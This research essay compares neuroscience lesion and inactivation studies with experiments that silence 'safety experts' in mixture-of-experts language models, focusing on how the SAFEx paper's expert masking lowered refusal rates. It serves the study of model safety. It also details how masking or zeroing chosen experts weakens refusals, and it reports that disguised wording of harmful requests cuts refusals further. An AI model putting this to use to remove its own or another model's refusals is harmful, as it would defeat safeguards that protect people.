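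A simulation suggested how this could happen. The researchers modelled HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next, helped by input from Nif. When they removed that input, many neurons did not reach the firing threshold, so the chain ran slowly and often stopped early. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more often just after the lesion. When the researchers then let each model neuron adjust its excitability to restore its usual firing rate, the chain ran to the end again. Other mechanisms could produce the same changes, but practice is unlikely to explain all the results, since the rats and the birds with lesions on both sides regained their skills without rehearsing them.

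Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour depends on its ongoing activity but not on any information it supplies. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can disrupt behaviour. Recovery after a permanent lesion is better evidence that the area was permissive, though *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the area might have been instructive, with another area compensating for its loss.

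Not every effect of sudden silencing is a side effect. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, silencing motor cortex with light stopped animals from starting or completing a learned reach for a food pellet. Unlike the lever task, the reach required them to find an exact position in space. One of Kawai's rats happened to make precise movements to the lever, and its performance fell after the damage. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared rats that had overlearned a single sequence with rats that followed changing cues, and concluded that the importance of motor cortex depends on how much flexibility the task requires.

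If these results also held for an MoE model, some safety experts might be permissive, meaning that later layers depend on them only because those layers adapted to the experts' usual output during training. Zeroing a permissive expert's output would reduce refusals, but replacing it with the expert's average output should restore most of them. This replacement would not work for an instructive expert, because the average carries no information about the particular request.

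A model also lacks the finches' means of recovery, so it remains in the state of a finch in the first hours after the lesion until someone retrains it. Brief retraining on ordinary text without any harmful requests would be the closest equivalent to recovery without practice, and it should restore refusal if the missing expert was merely permissive. Kawai's result suggests that an expert could also help the rest of the model learn to refuse and be unnecessary once training is over. Silencing that expert in the finished model would not reveal its role in training.

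### Diaschisis

The finches' temporary loss of song is a small, well-documented case of diaschisis. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* traces the idea to the neurologist Constantin von Monakow, who discussed it in 1897, named it in 1902 and gave it its modern form in 1914. He held that damage affects particular distant areas instead of depressing the whole brain, and that after less severe lesions, lost functions return passively as the effect wears off.

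Emmanuel Carrera and Giulio Tononi reviewed the evidence in 2014 and distinguished two main forms of diaschisis. *Compensatory Relearning Following Stroke* describes focal diaschisis as a drop in the energy use of a distant area, either at rest or when it should be active, and non-focal diaschisis as a change in how distant areas work together. Resting activity can be a poor guide to either form. In rats with small strokes, the thalamus looked normal at rest but responded less strongly than it should when researchers stimulated it.

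Diaschisis doesn't always fade. In one study described in the same review, the affected cortex still covered an area about 13 times the size of the stroke at the chronic stage. Estimates of how many stroke patients have diaschisis vary widely, which *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* attributes to differences in patients, timing, imaging and definitions. A scan showing reduced blood flow in a distant area does not by itself prove that the area has stopped functioning, and *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* warns against treating different kinds of diaschisis as interchangeable.

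The finch experiment is more convincing than most of the clinical evidence because the researchers recorded the distant area and the behaviour together, before and after the damage. In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Tononi told Williams that people could have suspected such an effect but that nobody had shown it so explicitly.

Diaschisis in a network would be harder to spot if it damaged only refusal than if it also damaged ordinary abilities. The rats' thalamus suggests that a later layer deprived of the silenced expert's output could behave normally on everyday text and fail only when a harmful request should activate it. An experimenter who saw ordinary abilities survive might then wrongly conclude that the silenced expert had itself produced the refusals.

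### Compensation within minutes

In magnetic stimulation, a short train of pulses through the skull can suppress an area of a healthy person's brain for some time afterwards. A scanner can then record how the rest of the brain responds. Gesa Hartwigsen reviewed such experiments in *Adaptive Plasticity in the Healthy Language Network* (2016). In two of them, researchers suppressed the front of the left temporal lobe, which is important for understanding what words mean. In both, activity fell in that area and rose in the matching area on the right. In one, it also fell in several other language areas on the left. In the second experiment, people with more activity on the right also responded faster.

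*Disrupting the semantic network shifts activity to domain-general brain regions* found an even quicker change. Stimulating another area on the left, which helps control the use of word meanings, immediately shifted activity towards regions that support many kinds of demanding task. In one kind of trial, larger increases in right frontal lobe activity were associated with more efficient performance.

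These people had suffered no lesion and had no time to grow new connections or relearn the task. If the extra activity maintained their performance, the measured effect of the stimulation would understate what the suppressed area normally does. The performance data do not rule this out. *Rapid Modulation of Distributed Brain Activity by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Lee, Siebner and Bestmann, 2006), a review of work on the motor system, reports that repeated stimulation usually does not change performance on simple movements, although activity changes across many areas.

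But the evidence that the extra activity helps is mostly correlational. People who find a task easy may both respond faster and activate the right side more. Unchanged performance could also mean that the stimulation was weak. In *Low-Frequency TMS Results in Condition-Related Dynamic Activation Changes*, performance also did not decline after stimulation of an area in the right parietal lobe, but activity later rose in both that area and its counterpart on the left, so the stimulated area may have continued to perform its own function.

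An experiment in mice shows that a function can be lost even when other cells quickly replace the silenced ones. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes how researchers labelled a small set of cells in the hippocampus that had been active in a place where the mice received cocaine. When the researchers silenced those cells with light, other cells that had been quiet became active at once. The mice then lost their preference for the place, because the newly active cells represented the same surroundings without the association with cocaine.

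Masking an expert in an MoE model guarantees a similar change of activity. If the brain results carried over, the model might refuse almost as often as before, and the load on a few particular experts would rise. Those experts might be compensating for the masked one, but an experimenter would have to silence them too to find out.

### The second lesion as a test of takeover

In 1877 the London physician Thomas Barlow described a ten-year-old boy whose two strokes amounted to an early natural version of this test. The boy lost his speech after a stroke in the left half of the brain and soon regained it. Some months later he lost it again after a stroke on the right, and after he died Barlow found damage at matching places in the two frontal lobes. The obvious interpretation is that the right side had taken over speech, though it may instead have been helping to control the mouth and tongue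 all along, as both sides of the brain normally do. The second stroke deprived the boy of voluntary control over those muscles, which can prevent speech even if language is intact.

Marcel Kinsbourne (1971) temporarily inactivated one half of the brain in a few right-handed people who had aphasia after left-hemisphere strokes, by injecting a sedative into the artery supplying that half. Sedating the right half stopped their remaining speech, but sedating the left half did not. In most right-handed people without brain damage, the result is the reverse, so the patients' speech depended unusually heavily on the right hemisphere. The drug reached a large part of the hemisphere, so the test could not locate the responsible tissue more precisely. It also could not show whether the right hemisphere had learned to speak after the stroke or had always been able to produce some speech.

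Yumi Murata and colleagues (2015) compared the effect of inactivation before and after damage. They trained macaques to take food through a small opening with the thumb and index finger, then destroyed the part of the primary motor cortex that controls the hand. After a month of daily training the monkeys succeeded 80% of the time, and after two months they were almost as dexterous as before, according to RIKEN's *Watching rehabilitation rewire the damaged brain* (2015). But two recovering monkeys could no longer grasp the food when the researchers inactivated the ventral premotor cortex, an area some distance from the lesion.

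RIKEN's *Remapping the damaged brain* (2015) provides the crucial comparison because the researchers had also inactivated this region before the injury. During early recovery, inactivation impaired the grip even when they confined it to sites that had not been essential for hand movements before the injury. If those sites had always been necessary, inactivating them earlier would also have impaired hand movements.

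Mitsuhashi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-dependent role of interhemispheric pathway for motor recovery in primates*, ran an even better controlled version. They gave two macaques a genetic modification that let a drug block the pathway from the premotor cortex of one hemisphere to that of the other. Before any injury, the monkeys gripped successfully every time, and the drug had no significant effect. The researchers then cut the main pathway for hand control on one side of the spinal cord. About four to seven weeks later, when the monkeys could again pick up food with their fingertips, the same drug made them fail much more often. The effect shrank as they recovered further.

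A third monkey, without the genetic modification, received the same spinal injury and the same drug. The drug had no effect, so its general effects on the brain can't explain the result in the other two. When the researchers instead cut some of the fibres between the third monkey's premotor areas, it had much the same difficulty as the others. The timing is less certain because there were so few animals. An intervention soon after the injury might show a dependence that one months later would miss.

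Hoogewoud, Hamadjida and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Functional Recovery of Manual Dexterity after Unilateral Spinal Cord Lesion*, tested seven monkeys months after lesions of the hand area, once their recovery had levelled off. The monkeys picked pellets out of narrow slots, some of which required them to turn the wrist. The researchers inactivated one area per session and checked whether the monkeys took longer to grasp a pellet.

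| Area inactivated | Monkeys impaired on the harder slots | Monkeys impaired on the easier slots |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining primary motor cortex | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Ventral premotor cortex | 2 of 5, with 1 unclear | 1 of 5, with 1 unclear |

The table leaves out a session in which one monkey had both premotor areas inactivated together. The injections had little effect on the other hand, which the undamaged hemisphere mainly controls, so they had not simply made the monkeys drowsy or unwilling.

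The figures for the primary motor cortex are the weakest evidence of takeover, although they look the strongest, because intact monkeys also need that area for fine finger movements and the surviving tissue may have kept its original function. The dorsal premotor result is more informative because, in earlier experiments, inactivating this area in intact monkeys did not affect their dexterity. Hoogewoud and colleagues had to rely on other animals for that comparison, which is less convincing than testing the same animal twice.

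Which area matters may also depend on the size of the original injury. Kato, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Functional near-infrared-spectroscopy-based measurement of changes in cortical activity in macaques*, studied two monkeys after strokes in the fibres that carry movement commands. The monkey with the smaller stroke relied on the ventral premotor cortex of the damaged hemisphere, and the one with the larger stroke relied more on the opposite side. Inactivating these areas caused deficits that injections of an inactive fluid did not. But the researchers did not inactivate the areas before the strokes, so the monkeys may have needed them even then.

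Sometimes inactivating the area suspected of supporting recovery does not bring the deficit back. *Reduction of the hand representation in the ipsilateral primary motor cortex* describes three monkeys that had partly recovered from a cut through one side of the spinal cord. Inactivating the motor cortex on the same side as the cut did not noticeably worsen their use of the recovered hand.

Vision is a clearer example of joint dependence. A monkey that loses its primary visual cortex cannot at first detect spots of light in the affected part of its visual field, but it can after a month or two. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* reports that damage to the superior colliculus alone, a visual structure in the midbrain, does not impair detection. But monkeys that lose both structures are completely blind wherever the effects of the two lesions overlap.

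### What a valid second test requires

The most important control is to silence the suspected substitute while the original part still works. Let A be the first set of silenced experts and B the suspected substitutes. With R as the refusal rate, takeover predicts

R(A) − R(A and B) > R(∅) − R(B).

Losing B must do more harm after A is gone than it does in the intact model. In the earlier example, silencing expert Q lowers refusal by 53 points once P is gone but has no effect while P works. If refusal had dropped by 53 points in both conditions, that would have shown only that Q was always important.

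Even a clear difference might reflect general fragility. A damaged brain may cope badly with any further injury, and a model that has lost one expert may become unstable when it loses a second. The experimenter should therefore take the same damaged model and silence other experts that are used as heavily as B but not suspected of compensating. If silencing them lowers refusal just as much, B has no special role. The experimenter should also test ordinary abilities at each step, for the same reason that the monkey experiments tested the other hand.

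*What can we learn from inactivation studies* notes that a deficit can look larger than it should if the drug spreads beyond its target, and can be hidden if some tissue inside the target stays active. Silencing chosen experts is much more exact than injecting a drug. But masking them changes which other experts the router uses, so an experimenter should compare masking the experts with zeroing their outputs before attributing the whole loss to their absence.

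These controls still don't show that B acquired a new function. If B had been a capable backup from the start, silencing it before the first injury would have had no effect, because A was still working. The before-and-after comparison by Murata and colleagues therefore fits both reorganisation and unmasking. The delay before recovery suggests that something changed over time, but B may only have strengthened a capacity it already had. A model with fixed parameters cannot learn between the two removals, so a positive result would show that the surviving experts already had the capacity.

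### Further damage that restores function

In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second lesion can improve behaviour. Cats with a large lesion at the back of the cortex on one side ignored objects in the opposite half of their visual field. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* recounts that the cats regained some ability to detect objects there after Sprague removed the superior colliculus on the other side or cut the connection between the two colliculi.

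The cortical lesion had apparently left the colliculus on its own side intact but unable to support vision. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* confirms that such lesions stop neurons in that colliculus from responding usefully to visual stimuli, which is another form of diaschisis. Sprague thought the opposite colliculus was inhibiting the colliculus on the lesioned side, and that removing the source of the inhibition released it.

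Later work supported the idea of release but not Sprague's account of where the inhibition came from. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that injecting the opposite colliculus with ibotenic acid, which disables neurons but spares fibres passing through, did not restore vision. The beneficial lesions had evidently cut inhibitory fibres that start in the substantia nigra, a nearby part of the midbrain, and cross through the colliculus to the other side. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* reports a possible human parallel, an adult with a midbrain tumour who stopped ignoring the left side of space after further damage to the colliculus, but a single case with a growing tumour is hard to interpret.

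The equivalent in an MoE model would be that silencing a second expert, B, as well as A raises refusal, so that R(A and B) exceeds R(A). This could happen if B's output reduces refusal and A normally counteracts it. Researchers have found components with opposing effects in ordinary language models. Silencing many experts could then reduce refusal less than silencing a well-chosen few. An experimenter who silences fifty suspected safety experts at once and sees little change therefore could not conclude that every smaller group of them can be silenced with little effect.

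The effect of masking B could be misinterpreted in a similar way to Sprague's result. When B is masked, another expert takes its place, and that expert could be causing the extra refusals. If zeroing B's output does not produce the same improvement, the loss of that output is probably not the cause.

### One large lesion or several smaller ones

An animal that loses brain tissue in stages may end up less impaired than one that loses the same tissue all at once. Depner and colleagues found this in gerbils that they trained after removing the auditory cortex on one side and before removing it on the other. Evidence from slow-growing brain tumours suggests the same is true in people.

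The interval between operations might help because the surviving half can support practice while other areas adapt, and because diaschisis from the first lesion may fade before the second lesion. The gerbils both waited and trained during the interval, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A better test would add animals that waited equally long between operations without practising, and examine every group at the same interval after its last lesion.

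Staging lesions helps recovery only if the remaining brain can adapt between them. The monkeys that had regained some vision without their visual cortex still depended on the superior colliculus, and Murata's monkeys could not grasp food without the premotor cortex despite weeks of rehabilitation. A substitute that the brain develops during a gradual loss can itself be lost later.

Staging should make no difference in an MoE model with fixed parameters. Silencing six experts and later another six leaves the same model as silencing all twelve at once, so the refusal rate on the same requests should differ only by random variation in the responses. If the model is retrained between the two removals, the order and timing could matter, as they do in the gerbils. An experimenter could compare one removal of twelve experts with two removals of six, giving both models the same total amount of retraining,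 including some after the final removal. Better refusal in the staged model would suggest that the six experts removed second had helped the others learn during the first round of retraining.

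## What a router does when an expert is missing

Surviving brain tissue may need minutes or months to take up the work of a damaged area. In an MoE model, the router determines within the same step whether another expert runs in place of the silenced one and how much weight the remaining experts get. "Removing an expert" can refer to several different calculations, which can give very different measured losses for the same expert.

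### One token through a top-2 router

For example, a layer might have five experts, from which the router selects two. For one token of a harmful request, the router's softmax gives the suspected safety expert S a probability of 0.40, and experts A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. The router selects S and A. If it uses these probabilities directly as weights, the gate mass (the sum of the selected experts' weights) is 0.65.

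Suppose also that S's output pushes the model towards refusing by 10, A's by 2 and B's by 8. (This is an illustration, as real outputs are lists of thousands of numbers.) The intact layer then pushes towards refusal by 0.40 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.50.

| Intervention | Weight on S | Weight on A | Weight on B | Total weight of working experts | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.25 | – | 0.65 | 4.50 |
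| Zeroing S | – | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Masking S, original scale | – | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Masking S before the softmax | – | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 2.83 |
| Masking S, then renormalising the selected pair | – | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 | 4.25 |

Zeroing leaves the missing expert's place empty and A's weight unchanged. All three versions of masking bring in B, but with different weights. Masking at the original scale keeps A and B at their probabilities from the intact model. Masking before the softmax divides the probabilities of the four remaining experts by 0.60, so that all four add up to one. Renormalisation divides the weights of A and B by their sum, 0.40, so that those two add up to one. Renormalisation alone doesn't bring in a substitute, since after zeroing it would raise A's weight to 1 and still leave B out.

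The same expert is removed in the last four rows, but the remaining push ranges from 0.50 to 4.25. Masking can also reduce the push more than zeroing does. If B pushed against refusal by 8, the three versions of masking would give −0.70, −1.17 and −1.75, all worse than the 0.50 left by zeroing, because a larger weight for B magnifies its effect in either direction.

The last row looks almost harmless only because the intact router in this example doesn't normalise its weights. Many routers do. With normalised weights, the intact router would give S 0.615 and A 0.385, for a push of 6.92, and masking S would lower the push by 2.67, not 0.25. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) notes that Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales its selected weights to sum to one, while OLMoE's sum to about 0.4.

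An expert's weight can determine whether it has any visible effect. Athmaram and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B select experts that usually process religious words while it continued neutral prompts. When these experts had a final weight of about 0.55, religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the untouched model, although the increase on a second list of words was not statistically significant. At a weight of about 0.27, there was no increase. Random experts produced no increase at any weight. So B might be able to do S's work but receive too little weight to have a visible effect.

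Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, derive the exact change in one layer's output when expert i disappears and the next-ranked expert r takes its slot. For a router that normalises its weights, the intact output minus the new one is

[w_i (f_i − c) − w_r (f_r − c)] / (1 − w_i + w_r).

c is the combined output of the routed experts when none is missing, and w_r is the replacement's score divided by the sum of the scores originally selected. In the example, w_i is 0.615 and w_r is 0.231, and the formula gives the same loss of 2.67. The loss is zero if the two terms in the numerator are equal, so the replacement must shift the mixture in the same direction as the missing expert did, and with enough weight.

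The size of an expert's output is a poor guide to how much removing that expert changes the combined output. Song and Zheng give the example of three equally weighted experts with outputs of 8, 3 and 10. Their average is 7, and losing the first without a replacement shifts it by only 0.5. If the third output is −10 instead, the sizes are unchanged, but losing the first shifts the average by 3.8.

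Under this formula, B replaces S only because it ranks next for this token. Masking A would also bring in B, and masking both S and B would bring in C or D. The loss from removing several experts together is therefore not the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, even within one layer.

### The scale of the surviving weights

Engineers face the same choices when they prune a model, permanently deleting experts to save memory. Pruning methods usually differ in which experts they delete and what replaces them. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, separated the two by fixing the list of deleted experts for each model and varying only the replacement. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Moonlight and Granite 3.0, deleting 25%, 50% or 75% of the routed experts in each MoE layer. The table gives average percentage accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests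 with half the routed experts deleted. Guessing would score about 40.5%.

| What fills the gap | OLMoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Moonlight | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts deleted | 66.8 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 61.8 |
| Next-ranked survivor, weights at the trained scale | 51.5 | 61.2 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Next-ranked survivor, weights at the other scale | 48.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 44.7 |
| The deleted expert's average output | 49.1 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 45.3 |
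| A simple linear approximation of the deleted expert | 52.5 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 48.6 |
| The survivor with the most similar parameters | 45.4 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 43.2 |

OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained without renormalising the router weights. Rescaling the surviving experts' weights in these two models, as common pruning code does, lowered performance by 0.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the model and the share of experts deleted. Moonlight and Granite were trained with weights that always summed to the same total, and at 50% deletion they did better when the surviving experts' weights were rescaled to that total. With half the experts deleted, all four models therefore did better at the scale used in training. This pattern is less certain at other deletion levels, since the two scales gave no detectable difference in Moonlight or Granite at 25%, or in Granite at 75%.

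Ali and colleagues tested only the two extreme scales, and an intermediate scale may work better. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) kept every expert but made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B select four per token instead of eight. With the usual renormalisation, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.65 points. When they instead divided the four weights by the total weight of the top 16 experts, which made the expert output weaker, the score fell by only 0.35 points, so most of the apparent loss from using fewer experts had come from the scale.

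Masking an expert in OLMoE before the softmax removes that expert and also strengthens all the others, so an experimenter can confuse the two effects. If the masked expert had a probability of 0.40 for some token, the others' weights rise by two thirds. Repeating the test with the other experts at their original probabilities would separate the effects, but the software can calculate those probabilities only if the model file still contains the router's parameters for the missing expert.

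These results come from much heavier damage than most silencing experiments cause. Ali and colleagues deleted at least a quarter of a model's experts, whereas *SAFEx* silenced 0.2%. With so few missing, many tokens would lose none of the experts they use, and an average over ordinary text could hide a large change at the tokens where a silenced expert matters.

Multiple-choice tests may also miss much of the harm. When a quarter of their experts were replaced with those experts' average outputs, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their scores on school mathematics problems, which required written solutions, and at most 17% of their programming scores. In Moonlight, using next-ranked experts instead of averages raised the mathematics score from 32.6% to 42.8% (the intact model scored 73.8%) but barely changed multiple-choice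 accuracy. Refusals are also written answers, so they may be affected more like the mathematics score. Ali and colleagues did not measure refusal, and they used base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and decline harmful requests.

### Whether the next expert is a real substitute

Masking an expert guarantees that another one runs, but the replacement may not do the same work. The most encouraging evidence comes from Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), who wanted to know in *HDA-MoE* which experts they could swap to move tokens away from overloaded hardware. They replaced one selected expert at a time with one that had just missed selection, kept the replacement's own weight, and compared the layer's total routed output before and after. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction and 0 when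 they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.949 across four models when the replaced expert ranked below first. Replacing the first-ranked expert changed the output more.

The similarity of 0.949 is weaker evidence of replaceability than it seems, because most of the sum stays the same. If eight equally weighted experts had orthogonal outputs of equal length, replacing one with another such expert would still give a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. Replacing a lower-ranked expert would usually give a higher figure, because it usually has less weight. The result mainly shows that a single lower-ranked expert contributes little to the total. If a safety expert ranks first at the tokens that determine whether the model refuses, it belongs to the more sensitive group.

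Even with a similarity of 0.949, the output can include a change at right angles to the original direction that is nearly a third as long as the output itself. If later layers use the direction of this change to recognise harmful requests, refusals could drop while the output as a whole looks much the same.

Rerouting can change a model's text while leaving its test scores nearly the same. With Huang and colleagues' rerouting method, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored between 70.1% and 70.7% on school mathematics, compared with 70.1% under its normal routing. But on encyclopedia text, the rerouted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 82% to 84% of positions. Many of those changes may be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but a different word at the start of a reply could turn a refusal into an answer.

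Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, offer a better test of whether experts are interchangeable. For each expert, they took the representations of the tokens routed to it and found the 128 main directions in which those representations varied. Across six models, the directions for different experts overlapped heavily. The distance between two experts was about as large as the variation within the tokens that a single expert handled.

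The experts that the router selected fitted their tokens better than matched alternatives in all 18 combinations of model and layer, which suggests that overlapping experts are not interchangeable. In three of the models, Tian and colleagues then held the higher-ranked experts fixed and compared a selected expert with the best unselected one. The selected expert fitted better in all 39 comparisons. This test is close to what happens in masking, which replaces a selected expert with the best unselected one.

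How well an expert fits a token's representation doesn't show what the expert does to the token, since two experts could receive similar tokens and transform them differently. Tian and colleagues therefore also measured prediction directly, by adding lower-ranked experts one at a time. Adding an expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Experts that look redundant from their inputs can evidently still contribute usefully. Tian and colleagues call this combination "coherent overlap".

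Ali and colleagues searched DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight for surviving experts whose output, after a simple rescaling, could predict that of a deleted expert. At most 3 of the 832 deleted experts had such a counterpart. In all four models, letting the router choose a surviving expert for each token worked better than always sending a deleted expert's tokens to the survivor with the most similar parameters. Any substitution seems to depend on the token, so it may be a mistake to look for one fixed replacement for each safety expert.

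In the most direct test, Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that the model normally used for a particular subject from one layer, and compared the effect with that of removing a matched expert unrelated to the subject. Removing the expert linked to religion lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They consider the test inconclusive and suggest that the model may have compensated for the missing expert.

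None of these experiments shows that a substitute expert preserves refusal. Song and Zheng warn that pruning can change a model's safety-related responses even when its task scores remain stable, and that agreement with the original model on safety-related text doesn't prove that the pruned model is safe. Testing for refusal requires giving the masked model harmful requests and scoring its answers.

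### Effects on later layers and later words

Silencing an expert slightly changes the representation of the token that the next layer receives. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, carries the difference to the tokens that follow. Attention and any shared experts keep running with the same parameters. They may preserve part of a behaviour because they were already contributing to it, without taking over the missing expert's role.

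Shared experts seem to reduce the harm from routing errors. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* reports that choosing routed experts at random in early and middle layers raised prediction error much less in a model with shared experts than in one without them. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, replacing a missing expert with the most similar surviving one scored 1.2 and 3.0 points below the best rerouting in the two models with shared experts, and 3.5 and 6.1 points below it in the other two. The models also differ in other ways, so shared experts may not be the whole reason.

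Later routers receive the altered representation and may select different experts, even if no experts in their own layers were silenced. *EAC-MoE* (2025) describes such shifts building up from layer to layer after quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. In one DeepSeek model, 95.9% of the experts that were no longer selected still ranked in the top 16 of 64, so the routers were mostly exchanging experts with similar scores. Unlike quantization, which disturbs the whole model slightly, silencing removes an expert's contribution entirely.

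A missing expert may disturb the next layer's router less than one would expect. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits each token's representation into the part a router uses and the part it doesn't use. The unused part changes little between layers, yet it predicts the next layer's first-choice expert about 65% to 75% of the time, compared with about 35% for the part the router uses. Much of the information the next router needs is therefore probably present before the damaged layer runs.

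*SiftMoE* (2026) derives an upper limit on the total error from choosing different experts, in which every later layer can amplify even a small earlier error. This is a reason to worry more about early layers, although a worst-case limit doesn't show that errors usually grow. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026), masking experts did less damage in late layers than in early and middle ones. The paper suggests that late experts may be more interchangeable, since the router scores them almost equally. But nearly equal scores also give each expert only a small weight, so each would contribute little even if no other expert could do its work.

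Athmaram and colleagues found that the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B had the most influence on what it wrote. They made the model process a colon in computer code with the experts it normally used for the colon in clock times. Doing this in the middle layers raised the probability of clock-time tokens to 0.418, compared with 0.076 for the early layers and 0.088 for the late ones. A substitute expert in a middle layer may therefore affect a reply more than one in an early or late layer.

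The effect can also persist through the text the model has already written. When Athmaram and colleagues applied the same change to every token, digits made up 79% of the output, compared with less than 9% normally. Applying it to only the first four tokens still gave 60%, probably because earlier digits make further digits likely. Changes of topic did not persist this way. If refusals behave like the digits, silencing a safety expert for only the first few words of a reply would lower the refusal rate almost as much as silencing it throughout, which would be easy to test.

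These changes all happen at once and without reorganisation, because the model's parameters stay fixed. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) attributes part of the damage from pruning to a mismatch between the remaining experts and a router trained for the full set, so better routing might recover some of the loss. But *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) points out that changing the router alone can't generally rebuild a missing expert's contribution unless the available replacements already come close to it.

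## Experiments that silence safety experts

*SAFEx* masked between 2 and 12 experts in each of four MoE chat models, and each model's refusal rate fell by about 20 percentage points. These drops were measured with other experts substituting for the masked ones. They don't show how much the substitutes helped, or whether masking a different set of experts would have lowered refusal rates as much.

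### Refusal before and after masking

To choose which experts to mask, the researchers counted how often each model's router selected each expert on harmful requests. They repeated the count on several random samples and kept the experts that ranked near the top in every sample. They then separated experts that seemed to detect harmful content from experts that seemed to control the response, and masked only the second group.

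| Model | Routed experts, all layers | Routed experts used per token, all layers | Experts masked | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 384 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 96 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 1,728 | 162 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 64 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The 22% in the paper's abstract is the drop in Qwen3's refusal rate in percentage points, from 93.6% to 71.6%. Qwen3 lost 23.5% of the intact model's refusals, and the other models lost between 24% and 28%.

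Masking twelve of Qwen3's 6,144 experts removes only 0.2% of them, but it can affect a larger share of the computation for each token. A token passes through eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all, so masking twelve can directly replace up to 3% of the experts that process it. The limit is also 3% for DeepSeek-MoE and Mixtral, and 5% for Qwen1.5-MoE. Since the researchers picked experts that the routers select often, the masking probably disturbed between 0.2% and 3% of the computation in Qwen3. Losing a quarter of all refusals is still a large effect for a change of that size.

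*SAFEx* concludes that safety behaviour is "highly concentrated", but the figures better support the weaker claim that a few experts have a disproportionately large effect. In every model, about three quarters of the refusals remained after masking. Either those refusals never depended on the masked experts, or other parts of the model compensated for their loss.

The paper also cites this concentration as the reason that disguising the wording of harmful requests reduced refusals more in an MoE model than in an ordinary one. The refusal rate fell by 48.4 points in the intact Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model from the same family. But the MoE model uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token, about a tenth of what the ordinary model uses. That could explain the gap even if no expert specialised in safety.

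### What the replacements contributed

*SAFEx* masked the chosen experts' router scores so that the router could not select them. Qwen3 therefore still ran eight experts per layer for every token, and its 71.6% refusal rate includes any effect of the replacement experts. An experimenter could measure that effect by zeroing the outputs of the same twelve experts without replacing them, then subtracting the resulting refusal rate from 71.6%.

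The paper reports no refusal rate for zeroing, so its results don't show whether the replacements restored refusals, reduced them or made no net difference. If zeroing left Qwen3 refusing 50% of requests, the replacements restored 21.6 points, hiding about half of the loss. If zeroing also gave 71.6%, they made no net difference. If it gave 80%, they lowered the refusal rate by a further 8.4 points, perhaps by pushing the model towards answering.

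Even this subtraction would isolate only the experts that the router brought in, because later layers and the experts that the router would have selected anyway could make up for a missing expert under zeroing too. The experimenter would also have to keep the total weight of the working experts the same in both conditions.

Shared experts could also compensate for silenced safety experts. *SEAL* (2026) proposes strengthening safety in them as a fallback for when routing goes wrong. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE have shared experts, which had not been strengthened in this way but kept running during the masking experiment. They did not visibly reduce the loss. These two models lost 22.4 and 20.8 points, compared with 22.0 and 19.6 for the two models without shared experts. The comparison is crude because the researchers masked different numbers of experts in models that also differ in many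 other ways.

### Random masking as a control

The 22-point loss sets the twelve experts apart only if masking other experts lowers the refusal rate less. *SAFEx* doesn't report a refusal rate with random experts masked, nor does it report how masking affects ordinary abilities. It does use random experts as a baseline in a different experiment, which trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a single expert's output. The classifiers did better with the suspected detection experts than with five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The detection experts' outputs therefore carry more information about whether a request is harmful, though the model may not use that information when it refuses.

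The closest thing to a control is a second selection of experts in Qwen3. When the researchers left out the step that required experts to rank highly in every sample, they selected 15 experts instead of 12. Masking those 15 lowered refusal from 93.6% to 86.6%, about a third of the 22-point loss from masking the 12. The number of masked experts therefore can't explain the larger loss.

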